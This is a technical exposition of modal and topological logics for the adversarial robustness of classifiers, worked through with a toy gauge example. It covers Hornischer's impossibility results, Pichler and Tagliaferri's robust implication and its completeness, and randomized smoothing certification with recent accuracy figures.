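| □*low* | [0, 5] | [0, 6) and (8.5, 8.6) |
| *high* ∧ ◇*low* | (6, 7), (7.5, 8.5) and (8.6, 9.6) | nowhere |
| *low* ∧ ◇*high* | (5, 6] and [8.5, 8.6] | 6, 8.5 and 8.6 |

The meaning of ◇φ changes accordingly: however small a distance one picks, some input within that distance of s has φ.

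An accessibility relation cannot express this reading. Any input other than s stops counting as nearby once ε is small enough, so no fixed set of nearby inputs determines whether □φ is true. Logicians call this way of interpreting □ topological semantics. Goldblatt and Hodkinson (2019) point out in *Strong completeness of modal logics over 0-dimensional metric spaces* that it is older than possible-worlds semantics.

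### Open sets and interiors

A set of inputs is open if every member has a ball around it that lies inside the set. The interval (6, 8.5) is open, since even 8.4999 has such a ball, of radius 0.0001. The interval [0, 6] is not open, because every ball around 6 contains inputs above 6. Balls contain only inputs in X, so (8.6, 10] is open in the running example although it includes the endpoint 10.

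The interior of a set is the largest open set inside it, and consists of every member that has a ball around it lying inside the set. The truth set of φ, written ‖φ‖, is the set of inputs where φ is true. Under the new clause, ‖□φ‖ is the interior of ‖φ‖. Likewise, ‖◇φ‖ is the closure of ‖φ‖, which contains every input that has members of ‖φ‖ arbitrarily close to it. The boundary of a set is its closure minus its interior, and for *high* it contains the three inputs 6, 8.5 and 8.6.

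Any union of open sets is open, and so is the intersection of two open sets. A topology on X is any collection of subsets of X that has these two properties and contains both X and the empty set. Its members are called open sets, whether or not they are defined by a distance.

With this reading, the choice of norm does not matter. The L∞ size of a change is never greater than its L2 size, and the L2 size is never greater than √n times the L∞ size, where n is the number of pixels. For MNIST, √n is 28, so a class that holds at every image less than 0.28 away under L2 also holds at every image less than 0.01 away under L∞. Conversely, a class that holds within some L∞ distance also holds within the same L2 distance. The choice between the two norms can therefore affect how far a class holds, but not whether it holds at some distance. Similar inequalities connect any two norms on n-dimensional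 space, so all norms give the same open sets. Hornischer counts this as a crucial advantage, because nobody has settled which norm is right.

The advantage does not extend to L0, the number of changed pixels, which is not a norm. Two different images are at least 1 apart under L0, so □φ is equivalent to φ. The same equivalence holds under every norm if X contains only digital images, because ε can be smaller than the smallest gap between them.

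### The laws of S4

Law T holds because s lies in every ball around s, and K holds because the smaller of two safe distances is safe for both formulas. Law 4, □φ → □□φ, fails on the fixed-distance reading but holds here. Suppose φ is true at every input closer than ε to s, and let t be one of those inputs. Then r = ε − d(s, t) is positive, and by the triangle inequality every input closer than r to t is closer than ε to s. So φ is true at all of them, and □φ is true at t. Since t was arbitrary, □□φ is true at s. For example, 8.45 is robustly "high" at distance 0.05, and its neighbour 8.47 is robustly "high" at distance 0.03.

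In exchange, law B, φ → □◇φ, no longer holds. The output at 6 is "low", but every input just above 6 has a small ball around it that contains only "high" inputs, so ◇*low* is false at those inputs and □◇*low* is false at 6. An input now loses robustness only if there are adversarial examples arbitrarily close to it, whereas before, one within a set distance was enough.

The system with K, T and 4 is S4, which McKinsey and Tarski proved complete for this semantics in 1944. According to Kontchakov, Pratt-Hartmann and colleagues, in *Topology, connectedness, and modal logic*, a formula whose only modal operator is □ is a law of n-dimensional space exactly when it is provable in S4, for every n. By contrast, the fixed-distance operator loses some laws with each added dimension, because they depend on a fixed radius.

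### What remains of Theorem 1

On the new reading, φ → □φ is true at every input exactly when ‖φ‖ is open. *high* has an open truth set, so it is globally robust without being constant, and Theorem 1 no longer applies. *low* is not globally robust, because it is true but not robust at 6, 8.5 and 8.6.

It is no accident that one of the two fails. A space is connected if it is not the union of two disjoint nonempty open sets (every path-connected space qualifies). Hodkinson (2012), in *Simple completeness proofs for some spatial logics of the real line*, presents the law that Valentin Shehtman used in 1999 to axiomatise the logic of such spaces:

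U(□φ ∨ □¬φ) → (Uφ ∨ U¬φ).

The proof is short. If □φ or □¬φ is true at every input, then ‖□φ‖ and ‖□¬φ‖ are disjoint open sets whose union is X. Since X is connected, one of them is empty, so φ is true everywhere or nowhere.

Theorem 1 has the same shape. Harding and Shapirovsky use an axiom for spaces in which steps shorter than ε link any two inputs, and it can be rearranged into

U(φ → □φ) → (Uφ ∨ U¬φ),

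where □ has the fixed-distance reading. Here it is enough for φ to be robust wherever it occurs. Shehtman's law also requires ¬φ to be robust wherever it occurs. At a fixed distance the second requirement follows from the first by law B, and without B it does not.

On a connected input space, any classifier that outputs more than one class has at least one class that is not robust at some input, however small the distance. Suppose all ten digit classes had open truth sets. The set of images not classified as 7 would then be open too, as a union of nine open sets. Since the space is connected, the network would output 7 on every image or on none. Izza and Marques-Silva observe the same fact, that every such classifier has an input where no ε works. A classifier that abstains at exact ties can make all its ordinary classes globally robust, but the abstention is then not robust.

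### Why Countermodels fails

Let T contain every globally robust behaviour, that is, every φ with an open truth set. Hornischer shows that Factivity, Robustness and Moore-closure then hold. The first two hold for the same reasons as on the fixed-distance reading. Moore-closure holds because the no-trick statement φ ∨ □¬φ is true on the union of two open sets, which is open. Since *high* is in T and not trivial, Theorem 2 implies that Countermodels must fail.

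Countermodels fails for the no-trick statement. That statement is false at inputs where φ is false but arbitrarily close inputs satisfy φ. When ‖φ‖ is open, these inputs are exactly its boundary, so Countermodels would require the boundary to contain a ball around some input. It can't, because every ball around a boundary input contains members of ‖φ‖, and no member of an open set is on its boundary. In the running example, the no-trick statement for *high* is false only at 6, 8.5 and 8.6, and these three points contain no interval. Countermodels does hold for *high* itself, since the output is robustly "low" at 3.

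In a footnote, Hornischer mentions a variant that restores Countermodels but loses Moore-closure. It admits a behaviour into T only if its truth set is regular open, meaning equal to the interior of its own closure. This rules out open sets with gaps that have no interior. *high* qualifies, because its closure is [6, 8.5] and [8.6, 10], and the interior of that is *high* again. The no-trick statement does not, because closing its truth set fills in the three missing points. Countermodels now holds for everything in T, because if ¬φ were robust nowhere, the closure of ‖φ‖ would be the whole space, and a regular open ‖φ‖ would then be the whole space too.

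### The continuity objection

Hornischer himself objects that far too many networks satisfy the some-distance reading. His stop-sign classifier outputs "yes" when its score exceeds 0.9. Because the score is a continuous function of the pixels, small enough changes to an image with a score of 0.93 move the score by less than 0.03, and the output remains "yes". The same argument works for a score of 0.9000001, with a smaller distance. So "yes" is robust on every image that gets it. This argument does not depend on how the network was trained, so it applies equally to a network with randomly chosen constants.

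With many classes and a highest-score rule, the argument covers every input except those where classes tie for the highest score, because a small enough change to the input cannot erase a positive lead. The network that Eykholt and colleagues attacked is then robust in classifying the clean stop sign, and just as robust in classifying the one with stickers as a speed limit sign.

In the running example, "high" is robust at every input that gets it, even close to the edge of the pocket. Inside the pocket, the wrong output "low" is also robust, for instance at 8.55 with a distance of 0.05. Only three inputs from 0 to 10 fail, and which output fails there depends on a convention. If the classifier output "high" for scores of at least 0, rather than only for scores above 0, "low" would be globally robust and "high" would not. On the fixed-distance reading, such a change only moves a few endpoints.

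The reading rules out the toy classifier whose adversarial examples are the rational numbers, since every ball contains some of them. But thresholding a continuous score cannot produce such a classifier, so the reading excludes almost none of the networks people use.

Hornischer considers several repairs. One is to require a minimum distance, since a safe distance below the computer's numerical precision is useless in practice, but that restores the fixed-distance reading and Theorem 1. Another is an operator that ignores s itself and looks only at the other inputs in a small ball around it. This does not answer the objection, because the neighbours of any input in an open class region also have the right class. A third is to keep the topological clause and change the topology.

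A suitable topology might come from human judgments of similarity. Hornischer expects it to be coarser than the usual one, meaning that it has fewer open sets. Tiny enough changes to an image's pixels should not take it out of a region that is open by human standards, so such a region is also open in the usual sense. The reverse need not hold, because a network's class region can be open in the usual sense and still contain only some of a set of pictures that people find indistinguishable. Continuity in the pixels would then not guarantee that the network classifies those pictures alike. To apply this proposal, someone has to specify which sets are open by human standards.

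### Robust implication

Pichler and Tagliaferri agree that the usual topology calls too many models robust, and they follow up the suggestion about human similarity. In their models X can carry any topology at all. They also add a connective φ ⇒ ψ, "φ robustly implies ψ":

- M, s ⊨ φ ⇒ ψ if and only if the interior of ‖φ‖ is nonempty and lies within ‖ψ‖.

The motivating case is an image classifier that also reports features. An image that is clearly an 8 should contain two closed circles. The ordinary conditional *8* → *circles* may be false at an image where the classifier accepts a sloppy 8 whose upper loop is open. The robust implication *8* ⇒ *circles* requires the circles only where "8" is robust, so such borderline cases don't make it false.

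The connective can also express a modest form of correctness. In the running example with the usual topology, let *high*⁺ and *low*⁺ stand for the ground truth. Then *high* ⇒ *high*⁺ is true, because every input that is robustly "high" lies above 5. The formula *low* ⇒ *low*⁺ is false, because "low" is robust but wrong at 5.5 and in the pocket.

The right-hand side of the clause never mentions s, so φ ⇒ ψ is true at every input or at none. It is definable from □ and the universal operator:

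φ ⇒ ψ is equivalent to E□φ ∧ U(□φ → ψ).

In the other direction, Uψ is equivalent to ⊤ ⇒ ψ, where ⊤ is any tautology, since the interior of X is X. The new connective therefore adds no expressive power, as Pichler and Tagliaferri acknowledge, but it gives a name to a pattern they consider central to the application.

The first conjunct, E□φ, prevents a sentence that is robust nowhere from robustly implying everything, but it also makes two familiar principles of implication fail. To show both failures, let β be the running example's sentence *low* ∧ ◇*high*, which is true only at 6, 8.5 and 8.6.

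- Identity, φ ⇒ φ, fails for β, because ‖β‖ has no interior. In general φ ⇒ φ is equivalent to E□φ, so it states that φ is robust somewhere.
- Strengthening the antecedent fails too. *low* ⇒ *low* is true, and β implies *low* at every input, but β ⇒ *low* is false.

A cautious form of strengthening still holds. If φ robustly implies both ψ and χ, then φ ∧ ψ robustly implies χ. This is because the interior of ‖φ‖ already lies within ‖ψ‖, so adding ψ to the antecedent does not change the interior. Similar principles are central to logics of default reasoning, where conclusions normally hold but allow exceptions.

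### Axioms and completeness

The axioms include all propositional tautologies, plus K and 4 for □. The rest describe the new connective:

| Axiom | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| (φ ⇒ (ψ → χ)) → ((φ ⇒ ψ) → (φ ⇒ χ)) | an input with both ψ → χ and ψ also has χ |
| E(φ ⇒ ψ) → U(φ ⇒ ψ) | the truth of φ ⇒ ψ does not depend on the input |
| (□φ ∧ (φ ⇒ ψ)) → ψ | the interior of ‖φ‖ lies within ‖ψ‖ |
| (φ ⇒ ψ) → (φ ⇒ □ψ) | an open set within ‖ψ‖ lies within the interior of ‖ψ‖ |
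| E□(φ ∧ χ) → ((φ ⇒ ψ) → ((φ ∧ χ) ⇒ ψ)) | the interior of ‖φ ∧ χ‖ lies within that of ‖φ‖ |
| (φ ⇒ ψ) → E□φ | the clause requires a nonempty interior |

The three rules let one infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ, □φ from φ, and E□φ → (φ ⇒ ψ) from φ → ψ. By the third rule, an ordinary implication between laws becomes a robust one whenever the antecedent is robust somewhere.

The fourth axiom in the table is the most informative for an engineer. It implies that if every robust 8 has two circles, then every robust 8 has them robustly. The list omits law T, □φ → φ, because it can be derived from the others. Wherever □φ is true, E□φ is also true, so the third rule, applied to φ → φ, gives φ ⇒ φ. The third axiom in the table then yields φ from φ ⇒ φ and □φ.

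To prove completeness, Pichler and Tagliaferri build a model out of sets of sentences. A set is maximal consistent if no contradiction follows from it and it contains either φ or ¬φ for each sentence φ. The construction goes as follows:

1. Suppose the axioms do not prove φ. Then ¬φ is consistent, and some maximal consistent set Θ contains it.
2. The worlds are all maximal consistent sets that contain the same sentences of the form Uψ as Θ. They have to agree on these because such sentences are true everywhere in a model or nowhere.
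3. For each sentence ψ, the worlds that contain □ψ form a basic open set. The intersection of two basic open sets is another one, because K and the rules make □ψ ∧ □χ equivalent to □(ψ ∧ χ). The open sets are all unions of basic ones.
4. An induction on the length of sentences shows that a sentence is true at a world exactly when the world contains it.
5. So ¬φ is true at Θ, which means that φ is not valid in this model.

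Steps 3 and 4 follow the standard proof for S4. The case of φ ⇒ ψ is new, and there the proof uses the last axiom in the table to obtain the nonempty interior. Since ⇒ is definable in the language of □ and U, a translation into that language would also have given completeness, but the direct proof shows that these particular axioms are adequate.

### Which laws hold for images

The model in this proof has an artificial topology that need not resemble that of any space of images. Pichler and Tagliaferri therefore leave completeness for metric and Euclidean spaces to future work. Because their language is equivalent to the language with □ and U, older results already solve much of that problem.

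Pichler and Tagliaferri's axioms are missing no law for metric spaces in general, since Goldblatt and Hodkinson show that the usual axioms for □ and U are complete even for a single metric space such as the rational numbers. For connected spaces, the only missing law is Shehtman's. It fails on a space of two inputs where every subset is open. If φ is true at one input and false at the other, then □φ ∨ □¬φ is true at both, but φ is neither true everywhere nor false everywhere. Pichler and Tagliaferri's axioms are sound for that space, so the law does not follow from them.

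*Spatial logic of modal mu-calculus and tangled closure operators* (2016) proves that S4 with U and Shehtman's law is complete for every metric space without isolated points, and sound if the space is connected. The space of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 meets both conditions, whatever the number of pixels, so adding Shehtman's law to Pichler and Tagliaferri's system makes the system complete for this space.

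Strong completeness, the part of their result that covers conclusions from infinitely many premises, does not carry over. Goldblatt and Hodkinson report that no standard deductive system with □ and U is both sound and strongly complete over a compact, locally connected metric space without isolated points, and the space of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1 is such a space. This matters more in theory than in practice, since any specification an engineer writes is finite.

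Pichler and Tagliaferri also list the complexity of satisfiability as an open problem. Kontchakov and colleagues answer the question for □ and U, where satisfiability is PSPACE-complete both over all spaces and over connected spaces. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. The translation of φ ⇒ ψ writes φ twice, so translating nested implications could produce exponentially long formulas. Replacing φ with a new atomic sentence q and requiring U(q ↔ φ) avoids this, so satisfiability is also PSPACE-complete with robust implication.

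### Minimal robust models

Where does the topology come from? Pichler and Tagliaferri propose that a person supplies it, in two steps.

As a first, heuristic step, the modeller labels some training examples of each class p as robust instances and the rest as ordinary ones. For example, a clear stop sign would be labelled robust, but one in a snowstorm would not. A classifier trained on both labels should learn the whole class region ‖p‖ and a core r(p) inside it.

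The second step turns the cores into a topology. The open sets are the empty set, X, the cores, their finite intersections, and all unions of these. This is the smallest topology that makes every core open. The smallest is needed because the largest topology, in which every subset is open, would also contain the cores but would make everything robust. Pichler and Tagliaferri prove that the resulting model is the strictest possible, in the sense that if a sentence without modal operators is robust at an input in this model, it is robust there in every model that contains the same cores.

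Their example has eight images of handwritten digits, s₁ to s₈:

| Sentence | True at | Interior |
|---|---|---|
| *8* | s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅ | s₁, s₂, s₃ |
| *7* | s₆, s₇, s₈ | empty |
| *circles* (two clear circles) | s₁, s₂, s₃ | s₁, s₂, s₃ |
| *line* (a straight line) | s₁, s₂, s₆, s₈ | empty |

The modeller has marked only s₁, s₂ and s₃ as robust, all of them 8s. The open sets are then the empty set, {s₁, s₂, s₃} and the whole space. Nobody marked any circles as robust, but *circles* is robust wherever it is true because its truth set equals the core of *8*. *8* → *circles* is false at s₄, but *8* ⇒ *circles* is true. *8* ⇒ *line* is false because s₃ is a robust 8 without a straight line, and *7* ⇒ *line* is false because no 7 is robust.

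Pichler and Tagliaferri take the last result to mean that slight changes to any of the 7s could alter their classification, since all the available 7s are poor images. The model does not support this claim about the classifier. The 7s lack robustness because the modeller did not give them the stronger label. If the modeller had also marked s₆ and s₈, these two would form an open set and *7* ⇒ *line* would be true, even though the network's behaviour would be the same.

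On a finite space, each input has a smallest open set around it, and □φ is true at the input exactly when φ is true throughout that set. The semantics therefore has an accessibility relation after all, which is reflexive and transitive but not symmetric. The images s₁, s₂ and s₃ have access only to themselves and each other, while each of the other five has access to all eight. So *8* is true at some image "near" every 7, which makes ◇*8* true at every 7, and no image is robustly without two circles. For *circles*, Countermodels fails outright, whereas on the usual topology it was a problem only for no-trick statements. More labels would remove these oddities, but an unlabelled image resembles everything by default, which is hardly how people judge similarity.

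The construction depends on the network only through the requirement that r(p) lie within ‖p‖. In the running example, a person might want "high" to be robust on all of (7, 10]. The requirement rules this out because the classifier outputs "low" in the pocket, but someone has to find the pocket to know that. Checking that every input in a region gets class p is a verification query like those for norm balls, but over a differently shaped region, and training on extra labels does not answer it.

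One could make the nesting automatic by treating "robust 8" and "ordinary 8" as two outputs and counting both as 8. The same difficulty then arises for the new output, since an attacker can look for small changes that make the classifier output "robust 8" on an image of a 3. Pichler and Tagliaferri report no experiment that measures how often this happens. It would be more secure to define r(8) as the union of the open balls on which a verifier has proved that the classifier outputs 8. Robust implication would then relate certified regions to other properties of the images, but the modeller's judgement of what ought to be robust would no longer play a part.

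### Bringing distance back

Pichler and Tagliaferri plan to add a measure so that the logic can express how robust a classification is. Their present language cannot do this, because an input on the edge of a core and one deep inside it both satisfy □p.

Hornischer suggests one such number in a footnote: the largest safe distance at each input, averaged over all inputs. If the inputs of the running example are spread evenly from 0 to 10, this average is about 2.05. Without the pocket it would be 2.6. The pocket lowers the average even though it occupies only a hundredth of the range and, on the some-distance reading, matters only at its two endpoints. But the average gives no guarantee for any particular input.

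Another possibility is to keep both operators in one language. Write □₁ for the fixed-distance operator with ε = 1 and □ for the topological one. Harding and Shapirovsky give a complete set of axioms for □₁, □ and U on connected metric spaces. One axiom, rewritten with boxes, links the two readings:

□₁φ → □₁□φ.

If φ holds at every input closer than 1 to s, then φ also holds throughout some smaller ball around each of those inputs. This law would fail if "closer than 1" were changed to "at most 1 away". In the running example, it would fail at 5, because the classifier assigns "low" to every input up to and including 6, but 6 is not robust at any distance. Harding and Shapirovsky's proof covers a single fixed distance, and the case of several distances remains open.

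## Robustness as high probability under random perturbation

Under Hornischer's third reading of □, □φ is true at s when φ holds for most random perturbations of s, rather than for every nearby input. One adversarial example close to s therefore no longer makes □φ false at s.

Each input s comes with a probability measure μₛ, which gives the chance that a random perturbation of s lands in a given set of inputs. For a threshold τ between 0 and 1, the new clause is:

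- M, s ⊨ □φ if and only if μₛ(‖φ‖) > τ.

Here ‖φ‖ is the truth set of φ, as before. Since ◇φ is short for ¬□¬φ, it is true at s exactly when μₛ(‖φ‖) is at least 1 − τ. With τ = 0.7, □φ requires a probability above 70% and ◇φ a probability of at least 30%.

Hornischer suggests a normal distribution centred on s, which avoids a sharp cut-off by giving less weight to inputs farther away. Uniform noise is easier to calculate with in the running example. Let μₛ spread probability evenly over the inputs less than 1 away from s, and let τ = 0.7. At 6.4, these inputs run from 5.4 to 7.4, and the classifier outputs "high" on 1.4 of the 2 units, exactly 70%. Above 6.4 the share is larger, and the pocket never lowers it below 93%.

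| Sentence | True at fixed distance 1 on | True with probability above 0.7 on |
|---|---|---|
| □*high* | [7, 7.5] and [9.6, 10] | (6.4, 10] |
| □□*high* | nowhere | (6.8, 10] |
| □*low* | [0, 5] | [0, 5.6) |
| ◇*high* ∧ ◇*low* | (5, 7) and (7.5, 9.6) | [5.6, 6.4] |

Law T, or Factivity, fails in the pocket. The output at 8.55 is "low", but a random perturbation of that input yields "high" with probability 0.95, so □*high* is true there and *high* is false. Law B fails at the same input, because *low* is true at 8.55 while ◇*low* is false at every input within 1 of it. Law 4 fails at 6.5, where □*high* is true but only 55% of perturbations give inputs where □*high* is true.

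The clause also suits systems whose output is random. Hornischer's example is a language model that receives the prompt "Tell me an interesting fact about Paris". A world is a prompt together with an answer, and μ gives the probability of each answer to that prompt. The model robustly mentions Paris if the probability that its answer mentions Paris is greater than τ. An answer that omits Paris makes the statement "the model mentions Paris" false in that world but does not affect its robustness.

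### High probabilities do not combine

Hornischer refutes law K, □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), with three worlds a, b and c and τ = 2/3. From each world, a perturbation stays put with probability 1/2 and moves to each of the other two with probability 1/4. Let p be true at a and b, and q only at a. At world a:

- p → q is true at a and c, so its probability is 3/4 and □(p → q) holds.
- p is true at a and b, so its probability is 3/4 and □p holds.
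- q is true only at a, so its probability is 1/2 and □q fails.

The two premises fail at different worlds, so their probabilities of failure add. For the same reason, □φ and □ψ do not imply □(φ ∧ ψ). The converse, which is all the impossibility theorem requires, still holds because a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts.

Philosophers know this problem from the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket will very probably lose, yet one is certain to win. *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, edited by Igor Douven, describes the underlying conflict between the principle that it is rational to believe whatever is probable enough and the principle that it is rational to believe the conjunction of any two rational beliefs.

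The lottery paradox can arise in a digit classifier. Suppose that, under random noise, the network classifies a smudge as each of the ten digits with probability 0.1. For any given digit, the probability that the network does not output it is then 0.9. With the threshold τ = 0.7, the network therefore counts as robustly not outputting each digit, although it always outputs one of them.

Under random perturbation, resisting every targeted attack is not equivalent to resisting untargeted attacks. The equivalence holds on the fixed-distance reading, where it relies on K. Suppose the classifier assigns a randomly perturbed image to p with probability 0.6 and to each of four other classes with probability 0.1. Then □¬q holds for each of those four classes q, but □p does not. An engineer can still combine robust properties by lowering the threshold, because if n properties each fail with probability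 at most δ, their conjunction fails with probability at most nδ.

As a possible remedy, Hornischer points to Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief, which roughly requires a high probability to stay high when relevant information comes in. The smudge would fail this test, because the probability of "not a 0" drops from 0.9 to 0.5 once we learn that the output is a 0 or a 1. Nobody seems to have worked out a full logic of robustness based on this idea.

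### Weak Factivity and τ-coherence

Since Factivity fails, the impossibility theorem applies only if the weaker form holds, which consists of □φ → ◇φ and □◇φ → ◇φ. The first part holds whenever τ is at least 0.5, because a probability above τ is then also above 1 − τ. For the second, Hornischer introduces a condition called τ-coherence. For every input s and every set A of inputs:

if μₛ(A) > τ, then μₛ({t : μₜ(A) ≤ τ}) ≤ τ.

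τ-coherence requires that if A is robust at s, a random perturbation of s has probability at most τ of landing where A is not robust. To derive □◇φ → ◇φ, suppose ◇φ is false at s. Then □¬φ is true at s. By τ-coherence, the inputs where □¬φ is false have probability at most τ. Those are exactly the inputs where ◇φ is true, so □◇φ is false at s.

τ-coherence holds whenever every input has probability at least 1 − τ under its own distribution. Hornischer finds this condition natural, since an input should count as similar to itself to a non-negligible degree. But it is strong enough to restore full Factivity. If φ is false at s, and s alone has probability at least 1 − τ, then φ has probability at most τ, so □φ is also false at s. Uniform and normal noise do not meet the condition, because they give each exact value probability zero.

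Uniform noise is not τ-coherent. A counterexample is a different classifier on the same gauge that outputs "high" only on (4, 4.75) and (5.25, 6). At 5, "high" has probability 0.75 and is robust. At 5.2 the probability is only 0.65, and 90% of the perturbations of 5 land at points where "high" is not robust, so the second part of weak Factivity fails for *low* at 5. For the original classifier, both parts hold for *high* and for *low*, so the failure requires a rather contrived arrangement of classes.

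The weak form is most useful for the language model. All answers to one prompt share the same probabilities, so whatever is robust at one answer is robust at all of them. The model is therefore τ-coherent even though Factivity fails.

### Avoiding triviality again

Hornischer's Corollary 3 applies the impossibility theorem to this reading, for finitely many inputs and any τ from 0.5 to 1. If weak Factivity and the other three principles hold, then □φ ↔ ◇φ is true at every input for every trustworthy φ. The probability of a trustworthy φ therefore cannot lie between 1 − τ and τ, inclusive, at any input. In the running example with τ = 0.7, *high* violates this condition at inputs from 5.6 to 6.4.

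Hornischer uses two worlds, a and b, with τ = 2/3, to show that giving up a principle can avoid triviality. A perturbation from a stays at a with probability 3/4, and a perturbation from b is equally likely to land on a or b. The only trustworthy behaviour is p, which is true only at a.

- p is not trivial, because its probability at b is 1/2, which makes ◇p true and □p false.
- Weak Factivity holds, because each world gives itself a probability of at least 1/3.
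- Robustness holds, because p is true only at a, where its probability is 3/4.
- Moore-closure holds, because □¬p is true nowhere, so p ∨ □¬p is equivalent to p.
- Countermodels fails, because p is false at b but ¬p never has a probability above 1/2.

This solution has a serious drawback. Countermodels fails here for p itself, so the classifier has no clear negative case, and the argument that made the principle attractive was about exactly such behaviours.

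Lowering τ to 0.5 can improve the results for the running example. □*high* is then true on (6, 10], which includes every "high" input, so *high* is globally robust without being trivial. *high* also has clear negative cases, since □*low* is true at 3. Countermodels fails only for the no-trick statement *high* ∨ □*low*, which is false at 6 and in the pocket, because those inputs are too few for a perturbation of any input to land on them with probability above 0.5. The drawback is that the threshold must be this low, since "high" is barely more probable than "low" just above 6, and any τ above 0.5 stops *high* from being globally robust.

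### From random noise to a guarantee for every nearby input

In randomised smoothing, a classifier's high probability of returning one class under random noise can guarantee that a second classifier, built from the first, is robust within a fixed distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They start with any base classifier f and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return on the noisy input.

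Let p_A be the probability that f returns p on a noisy copy of s, and suppose it is above 0.5. Then g returns p at every input whose L2 distance from s is less than

σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and the radius about 1.16. So if □p holds at s on the probabilistic reading for f, with Gaussian noise and τ above 0.5, then □p holds at s on the fixed-distance reading for g, with ε = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

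The proof looks for the base classifier that would make p lose the most probability:

1. Move the centre of the noise from s to an input s′ at distance r. The probability density at each point changes by a factor that depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of s′, and it grows in that direction.
2. The loss is therefore greatest if f returns p on everything up to a plane perpendicular to that direction and another class on everything beyond it.
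3. For p to have probability p_A at s, this plane must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from s. At s′ it is closer by r, so the probability of p there is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).
4. This is above 0.5 exactly when r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

No larger radius follows from p_A alone, since f could be the classifier in step 2. If the probability p_B of the second most likely class is also known, the radius becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))/2. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) emphasises that such bounds hold regardless of the model's architecture. Deterministic verifiers, by contrast, have to follow the network's arithmetic layer by layer.

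For the running example, let the score formula apply to all real numbers, since Gaussian noise can leave the range from 0 to 10. With σ = 0.5:

| Input | Ground truth | Output of f | Probability of "high" | Output of g | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | high | low | 0.16 | low | 0.50 |
| 6.1 | high | high | 0.58 | high | 0.10 |
| 7.2 | high | high | 0.99 | high | 1.16 |
| 8.55 | high | low | 0.92 | high | 0.70 |

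Smoothing removes the pocket because most of the noise around 8.55 lands outside it. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes this effect as smoothing out jagged regions of the decision boundary. The misplaced boundary at 6 doesn't move, and g is certifiably robust at 5.5 even though its answer there is wrong. If the narrow band had been a real class, such as a fault that occurs only at those readings, smoothing would have removed it too.

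The certificate applies to g, and f still outputs "low" at 8.55. Theorem 1 still applies to g, since g is not constant and its domain is connected. The certified radius of g shrinks to zero at 6, where both classes are equally likely. The safe distance therefore varies with the input, as in the some-distance reading, but here the user learns what that distance is.

### Noise and realistic images

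Gaussian noise takes an image far outside the set of realistic ones. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an L2 norm of about 194, while the certified radius is around 1. An ordinary network, trained without such images, classifies them badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that counting only the noisy images that still look realistic, in line with Hornischer's input space, can invalidate the certificate. If a filter discards nine out of ten noisy inputs and 90% of the rest get p, then only 9% of the original noise both passes the filter and gets p. The proof above controls this 9%, not the 90% share among inputs that pass the filter.

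In one of their counterexamples, the inputs are real numbers and σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy inputs below −1, which get class 0, and those above 1, which get class 1. At −0.1, 57.6% of the retained noisy inputs get class 0. Putting this share into the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the output changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. The formula gives the correct radius of 0.1 if it instead uses, for each class, the probability that a noisy input both passes the filter and gets that class.

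Khilji and colleagues also prove that the ordinary formula still holds if the retained set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its members. The set of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1 is convex, but the set of realistic images probably is not.

### Estimating the probability

For a neural network, nobody can calculate p_A exactly. The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues estimates it by sampling:

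1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns the candidate.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above 0.5, return the class and the radius that follows from the bound. Otherwise abstain.

The sample size limits the radius even when every copy gets the same class. With n copies, the best lower bound on that class's probability is then 0.001^(1/n), which gives a radius of about 3.8σ for n = 100,000. Reaching 4σ would take more than twice as many copies. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware, and *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU hours for 50,000 images.

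The lottery paradox applies here too. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but if 1,000 certificates each had exactly a 0.1% chance, independently, the probability that all of them were right would be only about 37%. A user who needs every certificate to be right therefore needs more confidence in each one.

The deployed program also has to estimate g's output by sampling. With 100 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' program classified an ImageNet photograph in 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Even within the certified radius, an attacker can make the program abstain often by changing the image so that the two leading classes each have a probability close to 50%.

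### How much smoothing can certify

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. ImageNet results have improved considerably since 2019. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses an image-generating diffusion model to remove the noise and an ordinary classifier to label the result. The two together serve as the base classifier, so the proof applies unchanged. This method reached 71.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5.

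However, the denoiser makes its own mistakes, so in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on denoised images whose noise they had adjusted to be especially misleading.

| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
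| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The newer figures come from only 100 test images, so each has a standard error of four or five percentage points. The improvement since 2019 far exceeds this error, but the lead over the 2022 figure of 71.1% does not. Larger radii also require more noise, which lowers accuracy even without an attack. The newer classifier's ordinary accuracy is 79% at the two smaller radii and 68% at the two larger ones.

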